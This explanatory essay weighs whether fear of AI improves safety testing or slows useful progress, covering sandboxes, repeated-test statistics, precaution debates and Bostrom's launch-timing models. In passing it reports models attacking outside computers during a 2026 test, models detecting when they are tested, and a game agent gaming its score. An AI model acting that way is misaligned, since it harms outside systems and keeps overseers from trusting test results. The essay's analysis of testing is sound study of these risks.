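# Does fear of AI make safety testing better, or does caution hold back useful progress?

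## What the dispute is about and how safety testing works

Companies that build artificial intelligence test their systems for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, usually before releasing them to customers. They test the *model*, the trained program at the core of a chatbot or an *agent* (a system that takes actions on a computer, such as running code, with little supervision). Testing takes time and money, and people who build and regulate AI disagree about how much is worthwhile. Some argue that worry about the technology reduces accidents by making engineers test more and release later. Others argue that it holds back cures, tools and economic growth because of dangers that may not exist.

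The heads of the largest companies argued about this in public in September 2026, after OpenAI models had attacked outside computers during a safety test that summer. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants companies to practise *pacing*, which means slowing the gains in what models can do, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took the other side at a conference that both men addressed. In *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Huang advised companies to pause and fix a product they find unsafe, and otherwise to "run as fast as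 they can".

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, who suggested a standard for both camps, which is to judge AI as people judge airlines. Airlines should run on time and not crash, so an airline that cancels every flight fails, and so does a punctual one that crashes.

### Three kinds of fear

"Fear" covers three different worries in this argument, and they push people in different directions.

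*Fear of the hazard* is worry about what the technology might do. It gives a direct reason to test, because someone who suspects a model could help an attacker break into a hospital's computers will want to find out whether it can.

*Fear of blame* is worry about punishment for reporting a problem or causing a delay. An engineer who expects a bad review for holding up a launch has a reason to keep an alarming result quiet. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that make general-purpose AI, treats this as a practical risk and lists signs of a healthy company. These include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. Outside testers face similar pressure. Companies give them access voluntarily, so testers "have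 to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Worry about a lawsuit after an accident is closer to fear of the hazard, since the harm has to happen before anyone can sue over it.

*Fear of losing to a rival* mostly favours speed. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion expanding AI over five years, money they can recover only by outpacing competitors. Governments have the same worry about other countries. President Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks competition can also encourage safety. In the post that Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, he argued that people will not want agents that ignore their instructions, so companies have a "strong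 natural incentive" to make agents behave. His argument is plausible for faults a customer notices, but weaker for a fault that appears once in 100,000 uses or one that hurts somebody other than the customer. Of the three worries, then, only fear of the hazard clearly favours more testing.

### The testing practices and what each costs

A **sandbox** is a computing environment, cut off from outside systems, in which testers let a model act. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a typical design. The model and the testing software both sit outside the sandbox. When the model outputs a command to run code, the software executes it inside the sandbox. Testers can restrict which tools the model may use, how easily it could escape onto the host machine, and what it can reach over a network. Riskier tests call for a full virtual machine, a simulated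 computer with its own operating system.

Sandboxes take engineering work and can make tests less realistic. The institute built its own toolkit partly because some existing sandboxes ran code safely but blocked the agent's access to the internet or files, which it may need for a realistic task. Both problems grow as models become more capable, because the sandboxes must be more secure.

**Pre-release evaluation** means testing a model's abilities and behaviour before customers get it. Good testers try to draw out the worst the model can do, because a half-hearted attempt can make a capable model seem safer than it is. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a single connection that had a usage cap and was shared with other testers. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, received a request for a harder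 hacking test built on unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. In these accounts the release schedule limits the testing, but safety concerns can also delay a release. Meta held back its agent Muse over safety and security concerns, for months according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026).

**Repeated testing** means running the same or similar tests many times. It matters because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a dangerous request ninety-nine times and answer it on the hundredth. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, points out that standard test collections cover many different tasks, while a product in daily use receives the same request over and over. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language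 Model Behaviors*, measured the chance that a given request produces a given bad behaviour, and found many requests for which it was above zero but under 1%. Testing each of those requests once would usually make it look safe. Each extra run uses more computing power.

In a **staged release**, a company gives the model to a few users first and to more as evidence accumulates. Anthropic took the first step in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. According to *The Deferral Trap*, the company gave it to selected technology partners so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. The drawback is that everyone outside the chosen group goes without access.

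A **release threshold** is a rule, fixed in advance, for which test results permit a release. The EU code calls for companies to define tiers of risk and use them to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the threshold a rational decision-maker would use. Let L be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release needlessly. The company should release once the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L. If an unsafe release would be a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, the odds must be no higher than 1 to 100. If it would be only twice as bad, odds of 1 to 2 are low enough, which means a one-in-three chance that the model is unsafe. Much of the dispute between the cautious and the impatient is about the size of L. Two people who assign it different values can read the same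 test report and reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake.

### The arithmetic of repeated tests

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials with no failures is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use under drug regulation when no case of a feared side effect appears in a drug trial.

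After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. That may be enough for a spelling tool. But a model that fails once in 10,000 uses will pass a 300-run test without failing 97% of the time, and will then fail about 100 times in a million uses. Ruling out that rate takes about 30,000 clean runs. The exact counts in the last column below come from Kaur.

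| True failure rate | Expected failures in a million uses | Clean runs needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 299,572 |

Each tenfold gain in assurance requires ten times as many runs, which is practical for short questions but soon becomes impractical for agents. If each run takes an hour, 30,000 runs on a hundred machines take twelve and a half days, and the 300,000 runs in the next row of the table take four months. The largest of the eight test collections that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, too few to rule out even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Jones and colleagues contrast the usual test size of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that models in public use handle every day.

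One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and if the engineers then retrain the model, the earlier clean runs apply only to the old version. The rule can also be unfair to a harmless product, because it gives the highest rate that the evidence allows, which may be far above the true one. A perfectly safe model with 300 clean runs still has an upper bound of 1%.

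Some methods of safety testing need fewer tests than simple repetition. Jones and colleagues took the few test requests most likely to draw out a bad answer, measured how that likelihood grew with the number of requests, and projected the worst case in a much larger set. Forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. Skilled attackers also reduce the number of tests needed. In an invented example from Kaur, an expert team can break an unsafe model nine times in ten but a safe one only one time in ten. A fixed list of questions draws a bad answer from the unsafe model once in a thousand questions, and from the safe one half as often. One failed attempt by the team is then as good a sign of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to the list. So the delay needed to reach a given level of assurance depends a good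 deal on the quality of the testing.

### When the test differs from real use

The 3/*n* formula works only if trials are independent, but test questions often come in families that reword a single template. A model that handles one wording well will probably handle the next. Kaur calculates that with families of 25 questions and a correlation of 0.1 within each, a test's effective size is only about 29% of its nominal size. Three hundred runs without a failure are then equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 3.4%.

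More runs can fix that, but they can't fix a test whose conditions differ from those of real use. If a model is safe in English but fails half the time in another language, and the test is entirely in English, thirty thousand clean runs would put the English failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but even three million would reveal nothing about the other language. More generally, Kaur argues that a clean test places no upper limit on failures in use unless there is some further reason to think that test and use are alike. Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. However, those queries came from ordinary users, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers type.

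Medicine has faced this problem for longer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to check any report of no harmful events by asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. AI is harder to test in one further respect, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Chan told Axios that evaluators are left trying to work out how such a model would behave outside the test. Under the EU code, companies can record how the test environment differs from the real world, which is a modest remedy. Some of these differences are deliberate, such as cutting a sandbox off from the internet, which makes the test safer to run but less like the conditions in which customers will use the model.

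### Four claims

The dispute breaks into four claims that evidence can support or undermine:

1. Fear of the hazard causes more testing.
2. Testing reduces harm.
3. Testing causes delay.
4. The delay is costly.

Any of these four claims could be false even if the others are true. A frightened company might issue warnings without testing more than before. Tests might miss the failures that matter. Engineers might run tests alongside other work and lose no time. A delay might hurt few people because a rival product is nearly as good. All four claims could also be true, in which case the dispute is about how large each effect is.

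The people in the dispute mix them. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that safety measures such as monitoring "have significant costs", though he said pacing would be worth them. Huang disputes the link between testing and delay, and calls speed versus safety "a false choice". Zuckerberg's own company accepted a delay for safety, but he doubts that such decisions require alarm across the industry, because customers already give companies a motive.

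Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 made little sense, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. But he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He also expects waiting to do less harm than his critics expect, because he thinks businesses so far use perhaps 5% or 10% of what the technology could already give them.

People who fear the hazard also differ on the other questions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills he does not believe that anyone can scale AI up safely. On that view, testing can achieve little if scaling continues. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model can do damage during training or internal tests, so a check just before release comes too late. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay that takes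 the prospect of an AI takeover seriously, warns against withholding finished models from the public, because a wide gap between what companies have and what everyone else can see leaves society less able to understand the technology and react to it.

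## Arguments for and against using fear as a guide

Philosophers and lawyers were arguing about whether fear should guide people long before language models existed, mostly over pollution, nuclear power and genetic engineering. That question is separate from whether fear of a hazard makes companies test more, which is about how people actually behave.

### Jonas and the heuristics of fear

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave one of the best-known defences of fear in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which came out in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for finding something out, and Jonas used fear to find out what people value. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," he wrote, in a passage that Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) quotes in *The Heuristics of Fear*. The argument runs:

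1. People see clearly what they value only when they face losing it.
2. New technology can threaten things that nobody has had to defend before.
3. So before using a powerful technology, people should imagine what it could destroy and pay attention to what frightens them.

Imagining what could go wrong helps testers decide what to look for. A tester who has never pictured a model deceiving its operators is unlikely to write a test for deception. But dreading an outcome doesn't show how likely it is. In Kaur's release rule, imagining a loss can improve the estimate of how bad an unsafe release would be, but the probability that the model is unsafe has to be estimated from evidence. Imagining a loss can also favor speed, since anyone who pictures a death like that of Amodei's father has a reason to hurry.

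Jonas had a further argument, which would break the tie in favour of caution:

1. Modern technology can have worldwide and irreversible effects, up to the end of humanity.
2. Nobody can be responsible for anything unless people exist, so the survival of humanity comes before every other good.
3. Nobody can foresee reliably which effects a technology will have.
4. So when the survival of humanity is at stake, a forecast of disaster should count for more than a forecast of success.

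Extinction is worse than delay because it leaves nobody to benefit from later progress. If a cure comes late, people die who could have lived, but others survive to benefit from it. This argument for caution applies to few cases, though, and doesn't justify holding back a chatbot that might give bad tax advice. It also needs some minimum standard of plausibility, or anyone could stop any technology by describing how it might end the world. And it doesn't clearly resolve cases where stopping is also dangerous, such as when the technology might prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone.

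Jonas called fear "an extremely useful first word" in the search for goodness, but not the last. He also warned against letting fear grow until nobody could act, though he thought his own time needed caution more than daring.

Warnings are hard to judge afterwards. Jonas wrote that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, and *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his view that it would be "the height of injustice" to mock the alarmists later because things turned out well. He is right that a good warning can prevent the disaster that would have confirmed it, but no disaster follows a baseless warning either. Telling the two apart requires evidence of the danger itself, such as a fault that testers caught and engineers fixed.

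Some critics think Jonas's use of fear as a guide leads to bad politics. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, discusses the complaint that Jonas entertained a benign tyranny, and a "noble lie" told to the public, to prevent ecological collapse. Dinneen argues in his defence that Jonas wrote those passages to alarm his readers, so that they would change willingly before events forced them to. That may clear Jonas of wanting a tyrant, but if a writer chooses a scenario for its power to frighten, readers can no longer treat their fear as a sign of how serious the hazard is.

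### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Precaution means acting to prevent a harm before there is proof that it will occur. Dinneen reports a general view that Jonas laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, although Jonas never mentions it by name. As policy, the principle is slightly older than his book. West Germany built its environmental policy on a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s, according to *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003).

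The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein considers this a truism, but a useful one, because almost a fifth of Americans in a 1998 poll wanted no costly steps against global warming until scientists were sure it was a problem. The weak version easily justifies testing AI models before anyone has been hurt, but it does not settle how much testing to do, because that depends on what counts as "cost-effective".

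The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm is serious or irreversible. It drops the condition about cost and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

Richard Stewart, a law professor whom Sunstein cites, divides the territory into four versions. The right-hand column below applies each to an AI model.

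| Version | Rule when harm is possible but uncertain | Applied to an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty is no bar to regulation | A regulator may require tests before any accident |
| Margin of safety | Stay below the level at which harm has appeared or is expected | Give the model less access than the amount that caused trouble in tests |
| Best available technology | Use the best protection unless the risk is shown to be negligible | Use the strongest sandbox and monitoring on the market |
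| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless the risk is shown to be negligible | No release until the company shows the risk is negligible |

Placing the burden of proof on a company makes sense only if the requirement sets a maximum failure rate, which the Wingspread Statement does not do. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate committee that, where the possible damage is significant, activities should wait until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Testing can never supply that evidence for an AI model, because more runs without a failure lower the upper bound on the failure rate but never bring it to zero. A company can, however, show in principle that the failure rate in stated conditions is below one in 10,000.

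For the weak version, Sunstein advises matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify a legal restriction. An AI company could similarly move from extra tests to a published warning to a delayed release as the evidence grew stronger.

### Sunstein's case against the strong version

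Sunstein's main objection is that the strong principle gives no guidance:

1. The strong principle forbids any course of action that might cause serious harm, unless someone shows it to be safe.
2. In the cases people argue about, every course of action might cause serious harm, including doing nothing.
3. So the strong principle forbids every course of action.

Drug regulation is his most familiar example. Long testing protects patients from dangerous drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them, so a cautious government has a reason both to require the tests and to waive them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. The US government considered cutting the arsenic permitted in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Each year, the change would have cost over $200 million and saved between five and about 112 lives, or roughly $2 million to $40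 million per life. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the expense would close some local water systems and leave people drinking from private wells, which could contain even more arsenic.

A defender of the principle can reject the first premise. The Wingspread Statement is about activities, and on an ordinary reading a decision to wait is not an activity. Sunstein replies that this distinction appeals to people because of two habits of mind. They feel a loss more strongly than a gain they never received, and they tend to assume that nature is safe unless humans interfere. Neither habit is a good reason to discount the harm of waiting, such as when a patient dies waiting for a drug.

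The second premise is true but proves less than it seems to. Risks on both sides produce paralysis only under a rule that treats them all alike. Suppose a company spends two more weeks checking whether a model will help people make a biological weapon. The delay could harm someone, but in most cases that possible harm is far smaller than the harm the check is meant to prevent. A rule that compares the two can settle whether to delay. Sunstein would agree, since he wants regulators to consider all the effects of a decision and objects to a principle that has them consider only some.

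He also argues that fear is a poor guide to the size of a risk. Frightened people tend to focus on how terrible an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. They also overrate hazards that come easily to mind, so plane crashes worry the public more than heat waves do. If that is right, fear of AI will lead companies to test more for disasters recently in the news than for mundane faults that hurt more people. This is a reason not to let fear set the amount of precaution, but it is a much weaker objection to Jonas's proposal, in which fear only suggests where to look.

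Sunstein also looks beyond expected deaths. He thinks a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves "extremely serious attention" and a lot of money, even though it works out at one expected death. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle" for a narrow class of cases, in which the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can reliably estimate its probability. Regulators should then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as *maximin*. They should still consider costs and the new risks their own measures create.

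Suppose the worst result of releasing a model today is an attack that kills a million people, and the worst result of testing for another three months is 10,000 deaths because a medicine arrives late. Under maximin, testing is the better choice, however unlikely the attack. But if the model might also have stopped a pandemic that kills two million people during those three months, release becomes the better choice. The answer depends on which worst cases are plausible enough to include, and deciding that requires the judgments about probability that nobody could supply. The principle still improves on the Wingspread Statement because it ranks the options, but people who include different worst cases can reach opposite conclusions.

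### Wildavsky and errors one can survive

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, objected to precaution on different grounds. He thought it prevented people from learning. His 1988 book *Searching for Safety* opens, as *Carrying the Fire* quotes it, with two approaches to risk, "trial and error, and trial without error". The argument against the second is:

1. Nobody can foresee most of the ways in which a new technology will fail.
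2. People discover the failures by using it, and it becomes safer as they correct them.
3. A rule that allows no trial without a guarantee against error prevents those discoveries.
4. So in the long run the rule makes people less safe.

Wildavsky also argued that safety rules cause deaths when they make a society poorer, because richer people eat better, live in safer places and see doctors more often. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, an admiring summary from a group that campaigns against regulation, he concluded that a safety rule should at least save more people than it kills.

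Wildavsky held to this view after a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979. Four days later he wrote a letter to *American Scientist*, headed *Trial Without Error*, denying that the accident had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

Wildavsky accepted the obvious objection that trial and error works only if somebody survives the error. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Weiner wrote that when a small error could spread into a catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". According to its publisher's summary, *Searching for Safety* also accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Jonas therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both would act in advance to prevent irreversible harms, but they differ over how often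 such harms arise.

To learn from an error, people must survive it, notice it, trace it to its cause and correct it before the next trial, which may be larger. When a car's brakes fail, investigators can usually find the fault, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has done, after many years and billions of users. Developers will learn something the same day if their AI model crashes a program, but they may learn nothing for years if it gives slightly bad medical advice to millions of people.

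### Does a sandbox make errors cheap?

Sandboxed testing seems to answer Wildavsky. In a sandbox, a model can delete files, steal passwords and attack a server without real harm because all three are dummies. Testers can see the error and run the trial again, so testing before release need not be "trial without error". Producing many errors this way takes little more than time and computing power, and by Wildavsky's reasoning a company should want more of them.

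This works for errors that the sandbox can reproduce, but some important errors depend on the world outside it. The American health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in tests on old records it was partly repeating the doctor's diagnosis. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also give a simpler example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became erratic in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for so long.

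Errors can also escape a sandbox, as in OpenAI's test in the summer of 2026, and then they can do harm outside it. Sandbox tests also can't show how society will respond, because hospitals, schools and courts learn to cope with a technology by using it, and we find out what criminals will do with it only once they have it.

Staged release can provide some of that learning while keeping each error small. Driverless cars developed this way for over two decades. Each improvement let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but safety concerns limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Their development also shows that Wildavsky's method of trial and error can be slow, so his argument supports rapid release less than people who quote it may hope.

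### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher in the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to overcome human limits, proposed a rival to the precautionary principle. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) grew out of a 2004 conference that his Extropy Institute organised. More starts from the premise that freedom to innovate is extremely valuable to humanity. He argues that restrictions also do harm, mostly through lost opportunities, and that the precautionary principle is based on a technology's worst case and the assumption that holding back does no harm. He concludes that whoever wants a restriction should bear the burden of proof, and that restrictions should be proportionate and considered only where the potential harm is both severe and reasonably probable.

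Max More wants decision-makers to compare all the options, treat natural and man-made risks alike, give irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, and set a date for reviewing each decision. Sunstein would agree with much of this. Review dates would improve many AI rules, since a restriction that made sense for one model may be pointless two years later.

The weak point is the burden of proof, which More places on the opposite side from the Wingspread Statement. When there is little evidence, whoever bears the burden loses, so assigning it decides the case in advance. Splitting the burden may help. It makes sense for an AI company to produce the evidence, because it has the model, the computers and the test results, and outsiders can prove little without them. It is then fair to ask a government that wants to ban a product based on that evidence to justify the ban.

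More's threshold would also exclude the cases that worry Jonas most. A disaster with a one-in-100,000 chance of happening lacks "significant probability", however many people it would kill. More's rule of dealing with proven threats before hypothetical ones has the same effect, because a catastrophe that has never happened is still hypothetical.

Econlib (2007) supported More by arguing that blocked progress is as much a loss as the losses people see. That is correct, and it also applies to the accidents that testing prevents, which nobody sees either. More lists X-rays, electricity and chlorinated water as things that precaution would have denied us, but Sunstein points to cases in which governments acted too slowly, including asbestos and DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women. These lists show that both mistakes happen, but not which is more common, because each author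 picks the examples.

### Fear and resilience in arguments about AI

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, updated Jonas's side of the argument in a talk in Berkeley in October 2025. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls being a child who saw shapes in a dark bedroom, turned on the light and found a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, people have turned on the light and found real creatures. He argues that developers grow these systems more than they design them, and do not fully understand the result. He also cites growing signs that models can tell when they are being tested or used, and the fact that AI has begun to help build its successors. He concludes that some fear is appropriate, and that it should lead people to look, publish and listen. He says that if the public is anxious about jobs, it should force companies to share economic data,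 and if it is anxious about AI systems with the wrong goals, it should force them to publish what they know about that.

Clark's argument can be judged apart from his motives, which critics attacked. Its weak step is the warning that "you are guaranteed to lose if you believe the creature isn't real", which assumes the creature is real. A child turns on the light because he doesn't know what is there. Looking is just as worthwhile if the shape turns out to be laundry, because a company holding back a useful product would benefit greatly from learning that its fear was unfounded. So a sceptic can accept most of Clark's proposals without sharing his fear. The talk gives less guidance on how to act on what is found, such as how bad a test result must be before a company should delay.

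Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptics of roughly this kind. They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, with large effects that arrive over decades, and they want policy to aim at resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover. They prefer this to prevention mainly because nobody can identify most of the risks before people use the technology, and because whether an action is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. The same persuasive email could serve a marketer or a thief, so email filters and staff training will stop more fraud than a cautious model will. They also argue that confining powerful AI to a few companies creates a single point of failure, much as the widespread use of Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s.

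Clark and his opponents both discuss a program that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. It learned to circle endlessly, crashing and catching fire, because hitting the same targets repeatedly scored more points than finishing the race. Clark sees the same problem in today's language models, which also pursue an imperfect measure of what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor think an agent built that way would be too ineffective in the real world to be very dangerous. In their view, any system has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and a system that takes its instructions absurdly literally would fail early. This is a sensible description of how a hospital buys software, but it fits the summer of 2026 less well, when models did damage during the tests meant to establish whether to trust them.

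They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the doubt. The comparison supports Clark's case at least as much as theirs, because astronomers took a speculative risk seriously enough to point telescopes at it. The astronomers also had years before the possible impact, while AI companies release new models every few months.

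Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no one can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to work from. Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle, designed for that situation, recommends guarding against the worst case. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do good, or at least no harm, if their assumptions turned out to be wrong. Clark could support many of these policies, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more openness from developers. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, accepts that their policies may be right but rejects their reasoning, because a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it.

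The sharpest disagreement is over open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor favour them, with some caution, because they spread power and give defenders good tools, but concede that they could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A company that finds a fault after release can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that thousands of strangers have copied. By Wildavsky's own reasoning, then, an open release needs more testing beforehand than a closed one.

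## Models of what delay costs and what it buys

Sunstein and More both want people to compare the harm of acting with the harm of waiting. By that standard, another month of AI testing is worthwhile if the risk it removes outweighs what people lose in that month. Several economists and philosophers have modeled this comparison formally. Their answers range from launching at once to waiting millions of years, mainly because they count different people's welfare and make different guesses about how much safety research achieves.

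### The break-even month

Suppose that an AI system would end all death from disease, ageing and accidents, but might also kill everyone. Count only people alive now, and count every death equally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 5 million a month out of roughly 8.2 billion people. Let Δ be the amount by which a month's delay cuts the risk of extinction. The delay saves more people than it costs if

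Δ × 8.2 billion > 5 million

so Δ must be above about 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points. A month of testing that lowers the risk from 5% to 4.9% saves about 8 million lives on average and costs 5 million. If it lowers the risk only to 4.97%, it saves about 2.5 million and isn't worth the wait.

A month's delay for testing lowers the risk only if engineers fix the problems the tests find or the company holds the system back.

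The assumption that AI would end all deaths on the day of its release strongly favors moving fast, since cures need trials, factories and doctors. If a month's delay led to only a tenth of those deaths, the break-even point would fall to 0.006 percentage points, or about one in 16,000. But the calculation leaves out any benefits AI might bring besides preventing deaths.

Counting years of life instead of lives also changes the threshold. Most people who die in a given month are old or ill. Suppose a cure would give each of them ten more years, while the average person alive has 40 years left. A month's delay would then lose 50 million years of life and extinction would destroy 328 billion, so the threshold would be 0.015 percentage points. But if AI also stopped ageing, an 85-year-old would have as many years to lose as a child, and the threshold would return to 0.06.

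Counting future generations lowers the break-even point much further. If extinction would also prevent 800 billion births, a month's delay breaks even if it reduces the chance of extinction by about one in 160,000.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) used the same comparison to choose a launch date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. As Bostrom summarises the rule, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background danger. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people would accept even higher risks.

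### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom has given very different answers in two papers because he counted different people. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live, including the enormous populations that could exist if humanity settled other stars. On this view, each year of delay loses a great many possible lives, but extinction loses all future lives. If the future lasts *T* years and each year is equally valuable, a delay of *d* years loses a share *d*/*T* of the total value. With a future of a billion years, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify up to ten million years of delay.

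That result assumes that humanity can wait safely and will eventually go ahead. Acting on it would also require people now alive to give up any benefit to themselves for the sake of people who may never exist.

The 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now lengthens life expectancy when

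(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

and this holds for any *p* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Launching now or never are not the only choices, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of launching today, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk. The best wait is

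*T* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Bostrom's results include these:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
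| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. Waiting is mostly pointless if the work achieves almost nothing, and there is little need to wait long if it works very fast, because it is soon finished.

If safety improves by 10% a year, the best launch date in this model comes when launching would still carry about a 19% chance of killing everyone. Waiting another year would cut that chance by less than two percentage points, while each person would face a 2.5% chance of dying during that year.

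Bostrom's 2.5% annual death rate is too high for short delays. He gets it from a 40-year life expectancy by assuming that people die at the same rate every year. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, using that rate in his formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is probably too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but on his own assumptions the best wait is years rather than months.

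A second problem is that life expectancy is an average, and a gamble that raises the average isn't necessarily worth taking. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that *p* could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The first formula would then favour a launch certain to kill 96% of people, because the other 4% would live long enough to raise the average from 40 years to 56. Few people would accept that trade. Some of Bostrom's later versions reduce the problem by giving less weight to the thousandth year of a life than to the fiftieth.

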